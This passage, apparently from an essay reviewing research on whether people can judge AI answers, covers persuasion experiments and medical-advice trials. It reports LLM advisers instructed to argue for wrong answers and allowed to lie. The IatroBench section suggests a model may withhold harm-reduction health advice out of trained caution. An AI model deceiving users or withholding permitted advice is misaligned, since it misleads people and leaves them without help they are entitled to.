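| 99% | Novice | 8 | 99 | 0.9% |
| 99% | Someone who accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |

With the 90% model, the expert's checking removes about two-thirds of the errors from the answers they accept. The novice's checking only reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to 9%, and the novice rejects 90 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones.

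The table also makes a strong case for deference. A novice with the 99% model accepts a smaller share of wrong answers (0.9%) than an expert with the 90% model (3.4%), so a better model can help a novice more than domain expertise would. It can also make sense for the novice to stop checking. Checking does more good than harm only if

share of wrong answers rejected × (1 − accuracy) × *c* > share of right answers rejected × accuracy

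where *c* is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the novice should accept everything once the model is right more than 67% of the time, and the expert once it is right more than 93% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, these thresholds rise to about 95% and 99.3%.

Participants in the tutoring experiment would have done better on average by accepting every label the AI gave. Its labels were right 80% of the time, and neither group reached that accuracy on average with any kind of explanation.

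Experts' underreliance also matters more as models improve. With the 99% model, about seven in eight of the answers the expert rejects are right. Suppose physicists mark a model's calculation wrong because it disagrees with their own solution, then later find that the error was theirs. Anyone who relied on their first verdict would have rejected a correct answer.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In an earlier paper, Mizrahi argued that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. This is a good reason to doubt expert forecasts and opinions where evidence is thin, but a much weaker reason to think that a lung specialist reads a blood test no better than a patient. Physicists can also make mistakes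 in a calculation, but redoing it can show who was right.

Deferring to a model is hardest to justify when its average accuracy hides large differences between questions. Suppose a model is right on 99.9% of ordinary questions and 55% of difficult ones, and 20 in every 1,000 questions are difficult. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but about nine of its ten errors are on the difficult questions. A novice who knew that their question was difficult would do well to ask an expert, even if they could not judge the answer themselves. But in the asthma case, the patient would have had to know that a carbon dioxide reading barely above the normal range made the question difficult.

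## Whether users learn when not to trust a model

Someone who cannot judge a chatbot's individual answers might still learn its track record, as people do with an air conditioning technician whose repairs keep working. A technician's track record is unusually easy to learn, though, because anyone can feel the result within minutes and hardly anything but the repair could have caused it.

Users often get late or unclear feedback on a chatbot's advice. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice come late, that a job application can fail for many reasons besides the advice, and that questions about history, politics or personal conflicts may never get a decisive answer.

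Users learn much more slowly whether to trust a model when they can't tell if its advice was right. Suppose a user wonders whether a model is right 90% of the time or only 50%. One confirmed error multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by five, because the worse model errs five times as often. Now suppose the user sees only outcomes, which are good 70% of the time after right advice and 50% of the time after wrong advice. Bad outcomes then follow 32% of the better model's advice and 40% of the worse model's, so each one multiplies the odds by only 1.25. It takes about seven bad outcomes in a row to shift the odds as much as one confirmed error.

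### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues tested how much people learn with and without confirmed errors. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. A helpful adviser was right in all of the first four conversations, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

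| Experiment, adviser and participant's confidence | Learned the right answer after each conversation? | Switched after helpful adviser | Switched after mixed adviser | Switched after unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM, participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
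| 3: One-line hint, participant sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint, participant sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: LLM, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used GPT-4.5 and differed only in whether students learned the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, students followed an adviser as readily after it had been wrong four times as after it had been right four times. With feedback, they became less willing to follow a bad adviser, but 61% still followed it in the fifth conversation, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In both experiments, the last question was one students had been unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

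The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It made persuasion harder by ending with the question each student had been most confidently right about (95% confidence on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question. With feedback, 67% of students followed the helpful adviser and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful adviser and 48% the unhelpful one. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it is not evidence that students could tell the two advisers apart or that they preferred the unhelpful one.

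The 67% is also a concern, since those students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, partly because the adviser had been right before. They learned from feedback which adviser was more reliable, but the feedback did not help them notice when that adviser was wrong.

Some students in this experiment saw a line stating which answer was correct, without an argument. They switched much less often than students who had a conversation (17% against 42% overall), but with feedback they too relied more on a helpful source than on an unhelpful one. Students may therefore have learned from feedback that a source was usually right, rather than coming to trust it through conversation.

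The fourth experiment switched to adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, they agreed with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A good record made the LLM much more persuasive but barely helped the human advisers. The humans often argued badly even for the right answer, which may be why they got little credit for being right. One said that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". When arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM.

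Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is "lost rather than gained". When people first disagreed with GPT-5, before it had any record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, so a good record could add little. In the third experiment, students began with firm answers of their own, and the helpful adviser did much better with feedback than without it (67% against 38%). This suggests that a confirmed record probably can build trust when there is room for it to grow.

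### Noticing errors without losing trust

Without feedback, people did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who disagreed with the LLM and got no feedback switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet they were no warier of the unhelpful adviser in the fifth conversation, even though they had resisted many of its claims. In the second experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one but still followed it 89% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

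The truth advantage was large only among confident people, mostly because those with right answers were harder to persuade. The researchers estimated that an LLM could talk 82% of people out of a right answer they held with 50% confidence, but only 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. For wrong answers, the estimates were closer, at 83% and 77%. But people cannot rely on feeling sure, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

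Correct answers also had no advantage over wrong ones unless students saw an argument for the answer, which gave them reasoning to find fault with. When students without feedback saw only one-line hints, they switched to right answers 25% of the time and to wrong ones 32% of the time.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

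The experiments do not show how well people learn from ordinary use. The first three tested only students at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback, so the finding that people do not learn without feedback comes only from students. The questions were deliberately hard, many close to trick questions, and students initially got about half right, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing for accuracy and had five short conversations in one sitting. The advisers argued for assigned answers and were allowed to lie, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually unintended and may be easier or harder to spot.

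The two-option questions may also have removed clues that people would normally use. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without any feedback. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but an answer to a two-option question cannot be wildly wrong in the same way. However, the advisers in the two-option task differed in accuracy as much as possible. Someone who cannot distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong is unlikely to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%.

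### Learning what a confidence score means

With enough quick, clear feedback, people can learn what a model's confidence scores mean, which is more useful than knowing its overall accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and people judged whether it was right. They did this 50 times, finding out immediately whether each judgement was correct and earning a cent if it was. Each colour in fact had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the scores meant.

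The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, it was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident one. In the reversed version, the AI was usually wrong when its confidence was high.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
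|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right, in the person's view = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50%. The number *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is the weight they give its score. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the probability they expected.

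At the start, *b* averaged about 0.6, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. If the AI was then wrong, the surprise would be −0.65. In the overconfident version, people changed *b* by 0.46 times the surprise after an error, so this error would lower *b* to about 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance. By the end of that version, *b* had fallen to −1.9, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as only a 13% chance.

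People found the reversed scores harder to learn from. In that group, 44% still judged at most 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The successful learners ended with a strongly negative *w*, which means they had learned to treat a high score as a sign that the answer was wrong. The others ended with a *w* near zero, which means they had stopped believing the scores but had not learned to interpret them in reverse.

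This result is much more encouraging than that of Jones and colleagues, but the task was close to ideal for learning. Feedback was instant and indisputable, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who interpreted them perfectly would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, there is no such pattern to learn. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. A person who gets one clear result a month from a chatbot's health advice would need more than four years to collect 50, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

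Feedback may also help less when people solve problems with an AI than when they only judge it. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments on reasoning with AI help in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with more than 1,300 participants according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Using the AI made people more confident, even when it gave them wrong answers. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback on it did not remove this pattern, and a faulty AI still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

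### Judging one's own work with AI help

People who solve a problem with a model also have to judge how good the joint result is. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied this judgment in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They had people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then estimate how many they had got right. In the second of two studies, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

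| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three problems, and their estimates of their own scores rose by about as much. People without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it. This result does not support Koch's (2026) conclusion from the research, in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, that AI widens the gap between how well people do and how well they think they do. Both groups were also equally poor at telling which of their answers were right, with discrimination scores of 0.62 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

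AI changed who overestimated their scores. The weakest solvers misjudged their scores by much more than the strongest when working without AI, but with it, scores bunched together and nearly everyone was too optimistic. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated slightly more, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

Using the model did not correct people's view of it either. Before the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would solve about 16.5 of the 20 problems. After working through all of them with it, they guessed about 17.7. It solved 13.65 on average. 59% of participants reported relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

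People do not always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, participants slightly underestimated their scores on a final six-question test. Those who had worked with an AI guessed too low by about 0.5 questions and those who had not by about 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Overoptimism seems to depend more on the task than on whether people used AI.

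The harm is clearest when the AI is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and they used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 17% of the questions, got 28% right and rated their confidence at 30 on average. People who could consult the AI declined 1%, got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76 on average.

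Financial incentives helped a little. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with access to the AI, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked the AI for advice less often. But people without AI declined 41% of questions under the same rules. The effect was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries, rather than on request.

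Users became more confident with AI help on both the law school problems and the film questions. Their scores rose on the law school problems, because the AI was better than most of them, but fell on the film questions. Feeling surer after consulting a model is therefore weak evidence that it helped.

### From easy questions to hard ones

If a user carefully checks 50 of a model's answers to one kind of question and finds no errors, the user can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on that kind of question is below about 6%, provided the answers are a fair sample. But people mostly check what is easy to check, such as a recipe, a spreadsheet formula or the opening hours of a museum. Those checks don't show how often the model is wrong about drug interactions or custody law.

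A model that handles easy questions well is more likely to handle hard ones well than a model that fails them, so a record on easy questions is useful for choosing between models. It is a much worse guide to how far to trust the chosen model on a hard question. Users tend to test models where they are strongest, because developers can train models on the same easy checks, so users tend to overestimate how well the model will do on hard questions.

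People can allow for this with a human adviser because they know roughly which questions are hard for a person, but they have less idea which are hard for a model. Anyone watching *Like a Cat on a Highway* could name the vehicle that a character called Monica drives. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash about this and other films. The models were often right about the other films, but all three got Monica's vehicle wrong. A user who had checked the earlier answers would have had good reason to trust the models and no obvious reason to check that one.

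The first experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how strong such trust can be. An adviser was right four times, and feedback confirmed this each time. The adviser then argued for a false answer to a question the student was unsure about, and persuaded the student in 96% of those conversations.

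## Health advice

Patients know things a chatbot doesn't, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse, but they often don't know which of these facts matter. To get good advice, even from a knowledgeable model, they have to give it the right details and then recognise the right advice in its reply.

### A trial of 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people use LLMs for medical help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and included irrelevant details. The doctors agreed on the right action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario should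 bring to mind.

The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios, choose a course of action and name every medical condition they considered relevant. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

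| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

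On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that LLM users had, and they were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags. They chose the right course of action about as often as LLM users did. People in all four groups tended to choose a less urgent course of action than the doctors had.

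These results date from August to October 2024, and all three models have long been superseded. The scenarios covered common conditions, which may have favoured people who relied on searching and their own knowledge. The participants were not actually ill, so they did not have a real patient's fear or motivation.

### Missing details and missed errors

Some of the loss came from what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message in 16 of them left out information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which led the model to give a narrow answer. Doctors interview patients because a patient who doesn't know that a symptom matters has no reason to mention it.

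Missing details are probably only part of the reason for the drop from the first row of the table to the second. The researchers asked the models directly for a list of conditions, while a participant might ask only whether to go to hospital and get a reply that named no conditions.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. Two others focused their replies on a single unimportant term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The second person had described the symptoms clearly, but only someone who already knew the warning signs of a brain haemorrhage would have had a reason to reject the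 reply.

Participants often failed to pick out the right condition even when it appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been about 34% correct, so participants' own judgement added little. If every condition they listed came from the conversations, they kept a little over two-thirds of the correct suggestions and a little over half of the incorrect ones.

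The study did not penalize participants for naming a wrong condition, so someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one in 66% to 73% of cases, about twice as often as participants did. Copying would help a real patient less, because a list with two wrong conditions for every right one gives little idea of what to do next.

Better design could fix some of these problems. A model that asks good questions can bring out a symptom the user left out, and a model that gives one clear recommendation leaves the user less to sort through. But if that recommendation is wrong, the user is no better able to tell than the person who was told to lie down in a dark room.

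Developers would also have had trouble predicting the trial's results from their usual tests. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them in the trial scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

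### A newer model and trained users

Newer models may well help people more. In the closest comparable trial with a 2026 model, the users were physicians. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American physicians in general fields to write treatment plans for six cases each. The physicians could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches, for two cases. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for another two and could use any tool they liked for the last two.

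The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they scored below leading models working alone. They sent GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages in the cases where they used it, and they left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Plans that combined the physicians' own ideas with everything it recommended would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the recommendations it gave them.

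The physicians gained something from the model, unlike the public in the British trial. They may have benefited from their training, from the stronger model, or from being given a written case instead of symptoms to describe. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell. But both groups left out correct advice that was on their screens, so domain expertise does not fully solve that problem.

### How lay readers rate a finished answer

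Judging a single finished answer is simpler than getting one out of a conversation. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied the simpler task with 300 people in three experiments, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). They took questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask registered physicians questions, and had the AI model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. The researchers classed 44% of the 150 AI answers as low-accuracy because most of the verdicts on them were "maybe" or worse.

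In the second experiment, 96 people rated a random selection of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI answer | Low-accuracy AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

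Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The small differences in the AI's favour could be due to chance. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. They were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

The comparison favors GPT-3, however, because the doctors' answers were hurried forum replies. One reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, misspelled "circulation" as "circulaiton". Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, which may have lowered the doctors' other ratings.

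An answer could also be labeled "low-accuracy" even if no physician had called it wrong. The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate answers without knowing the source, they rated the AI's and the doctors' about equally accurate. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable to trust. Still, the experiment shows that lay readers' ratings barely reflected the physicians' doubts. The share of answers that readers judged valid was only 8 percentage points higher among those the physicians had approved.

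*But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron, gives a much more favourable picture of lay judgement. The 115 participants read 15 chatbot replies, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, and people rated inaccurate advice about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of participants agreed that a reply was accurate when it was, and 23% agreed when it was not.

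These participants distinguished accurate from inaccurate advice far better than those in Shekar and colleagues' study, and the choice of errors probably explains much of the difference. Only 11% accepted an inaccurate reply telling a person with recurring heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn is never dangerous. But 36% accepted the inaccurate reply that attributed headaches and visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, which sounds sensible. People can reject bad advice that conflicts with what they already know, but their knowledge offers little protection when the advice matches what they would have guessed.

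A recent experiment supports this explanation. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that participants judged health advice from nurses and from AI in similar ways, largely by whether it matched their intuitive expectations. By that test, the asthma patient in the first example would have had no reason for suspicion, because the carbon dioxide reading looked minor and the reply treated it as minor.

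### Tone and conversational style

Denecke and Gabarron also found that participants thought the chatbot sounded fairly confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. Participants' confidence ratings for the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, were much more closely related to the accuracy of its advice than to its wording.

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
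| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

These are averages of the published ratings for each scenario. They suggest that finding advice believable may lead people to hear it as confident, which would reverse the usual account that a confident tone makes people believe it.

The survey cannot show whether tone affected how many people were misled, because the replies differed in much more than tone. The two inaccurate replies with tentative wording misled more people than any of the three with confident wording, but they may simply have contained more plausible mistakes. Everyone read the replies in the same order, and the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. They also judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without a clinician. Participants only said what they would do in imaginary situations.

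Another experiment varied the assistant's style while keeping the false advice the same. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. The assistant was highly conversational with half of the participants and much less so with the others. According to a Russian news summary, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the conversational version added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and showed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing.

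People found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version. That version seemed less cold and mechanical, which was enough to raise their trust even though they did not see it as more accurate or objective. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the work, Liao gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

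A friendlier manner made the false information more credible, but this does not mean that most people believed the claim about ginger. The result is also consistent with the survey's finding about tone, because small talk and remembered details differ from words such as "probably", and people may respond to one but not the other. The experiment tested only false information, so it can't show whether a conversational style would raise trust in true advice by the same amount. If it would, the style makes users more trusting but no worse at telling true advice from false.

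Some participants could check the information by pressing a button, and half of those free to choose (61 of 122) did so. People may check less often when no button prompts them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked what they learned and 30 had followed the advice. People were less likely to check or follow information from chatbots than information from search engines and health websites.

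### How often the advice is wrong

The harm from misplaced trust depends on how often the advice is wrong. For health advice, the error rate varies with who is asking, what they ask and what counts as an error. Three tests give an idea of the range.

Wu and colleagues built their NOHARM benchmark from real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases, each with ten variants that change details without changing the right advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant an answer should include the action, and 3 or less meant it should not. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rating the action put it at the extreme end of the scale.

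The researchers' main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four tools that search medical literature before answering. The second test is the ChatGPT Health experiment that included the asthma patient. In the third, Draelos and colleagues asked several older models 222 patient questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports the results of this third test.

| Test | Who was asking | What counted as an error | Error rate |
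|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Physicians consulting specialists | Potential for severe harm | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system |
| ChatGPT Health | Imaginary patients | Advice not urgent enough in an emergency | 52% of emergency cases |
| Draelos and colleagues | Patients | Unsafe answer | 5% to 13% of questions, depending on the model |

The error rate for ChatGPT Health is the most alarming figure, but it depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The tool made no errors on stroke and three other emergencies, so a test with more scenarios like those would have produced a much lower rate.

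OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first point is partly fair, because the tool could not ask questions. But a lack of information does not explain the asthma result. Only four of the 32 answers were urgent enough, so even when the prompt included the test results, at least 12 of the 16 answers were wrong.

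NOHARM's automated grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling or follow-up. The cases were also puzzling enough for a physician to ask a specialist about them, so the error rates do not apply to everyday questions. The large difference between the best and worst systems is more reliable than the rates themselves, because all the systems were tested on the same cases and scored by the same grader. The four tools that search medical literature had the lowest error rates, but a patient choosing between chatbots cannot easily see such differences.

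In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue treatment with the drug nivolumab despite a severe reaction to it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called a cautious second attempt reasonable given her wishes. It listed three drugs to give beforehand and recommended a slower infusion, with checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but a patient might well prefer it because it gives her what she wants, with detailed precautions.

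### What an answer leaves out

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, meaning that the answer left out something it should have recommended. Omissions are harder for a lay reader to catch than false statements. For example, someone with an ordinary urinary infection needs a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice on when to come back. If a chatbot recommends the right test and antibiotic but doesn't say when to come back, a careful patient could confirm every statement in the answer and still not know that fever and back pain may mean the infection has reached the kidneys.

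A reader can type a false statement into a search engine, show it to a pharmacist or notice that it conflicts with something they remember. If the advice leaves something out, the reader has nothing to look up and has to think of the missing item without help, which is harder than recognising it. Many people would agree that fever is a warning sign if someone asked them, but far fewer would think of it on their own while reading a reply about antibiotics.

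The correct parts of the answer can also make it harder to notice what is missing. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. A reply that gives eight correct recommendations but omits a ninth looks thorough, and nothing in it indicates the omission. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive" to people who trust it.

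Lay readers can still notice an omission when the missing advice is common knowledge. Most adults would find it odd if a reply about crushing chest pain never mentioned calling an ambulance. Readers can also compare two answers and notice what only one of them includes. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that having a different model review an answer worked slightly better than having a model review its own. This is probably because different models tend to miss different things.

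Models sometimes leave out health advice even when they have the relevant knowledge. In NOHARM, general-purpose LLMs scored better when the instructions asked for complete recommendations, so they must already have had some of the missing information. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark devoted to omissions, also suggests this. It scores the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while four of the five other models scored 0.2 or less. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios from another category. A model with such uneven results may be leaving out advice because its developers trained it to be careful with certain subjects. Readers cannot tell from an incomplete answer whether the model was being cautious or lacked the knowledge.

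### When there is no doctor to ask

The errors have to be weighed against what people would do without a chatbot. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT medical questions, according to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*. Most healthcare conversations with it happen when clinics are closed, so many of these people would otherwise have to wait.

Waiting can be dangerous too. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of their cases. Every LLM they tested had a lower rate, ranging from 2.9% for the best to 24.6% for the worst. Patients could not achieve all of this improvement on their own, because many of the recommended actions were tests and prescriptions that only a clinician can order. But knowing which test to ask for, or that a symptom needs prompt care, can still be valuable.

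The strongest evidence of what AI can do in medicine comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

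In these comparisons, the AI performed much better than doctors working under the same conditions. But the information came from simulated cases, which answered the questions and returned the results of any test the system ordered. A real patient may misunderstand a question, forget when a symptom started or leave out something embarrassing, and cannot get an immediate blood test at home. The results are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do with good information, but much weaker evidence of how well patients can supply it.

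MAI-DxO, however, had to work out what to ask, the skill the models in the British trial most obviously lacked. A chatbot that questioned patients as skilfully could recover many of the details they leave out. If it then gave a single diagnosis that was right about 80% of the time, most patients would do better to accept it than to choose which parts of its advice to accept, as participants in that trial did.

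How much a chatbot adds also depends on what other help the patient has. People in the British trial without an LLM could search the web and read the NHS website, and they did at least as well as those with a chatbot. Someone with no reliable health website in their own language and no clinic within a day's travel might gain far more from the same model, but the trial included nobody in that position.

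## Relationships and other personal decisions

While doctors can often judge whether health advice is right or wrong, no panel of experts can do so for advice on whether to leave a partner or forgive a sister. Advice about these personal decisions can still be good or bad, but it is harder to say what would make it accurate.

### What accuracy can mean without an answer key

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their partner has answered messages slowly for two weeks, looked at a phone all through dinner and cancelled a weekend away. The chatbot replies that the partner is losing interest and that it may be time to move on.

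One test of this reply is whether its statements about the situation are true. There is a fact about whether the partner is losing interest, even if nobody ever learns it. Another test is whether the reply's confidence fits the evidence, which is one person's account. A third is whether that person would still endorse the advice after hearing the partner's side and seeing how things went. This third test stretches the definition of accuracy used so far because it depends on the person's own judgment, though a better-informed one. It is also hard to apply, because people who have made a big decision have a motive to approve of it afterwards.

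Someone who asks a chatbot why their partner has become distant knows the events better than any chatbot could, and would notice if the reply got one wrong. They can't check its account of the partner's motives as easily. Slow replies and a cancelled weekend could mean that the partner is losing interest, but also that they are about to lose a job, hiding an illness or still hurt by something said at a party. To tell which explanation is right, the user would need to know what the partner is thinking, which is probably why they asked. Because they know the relationship well, they may not realise that they are guessing, whereas a patient usually realises that they can't interpret a blood test.

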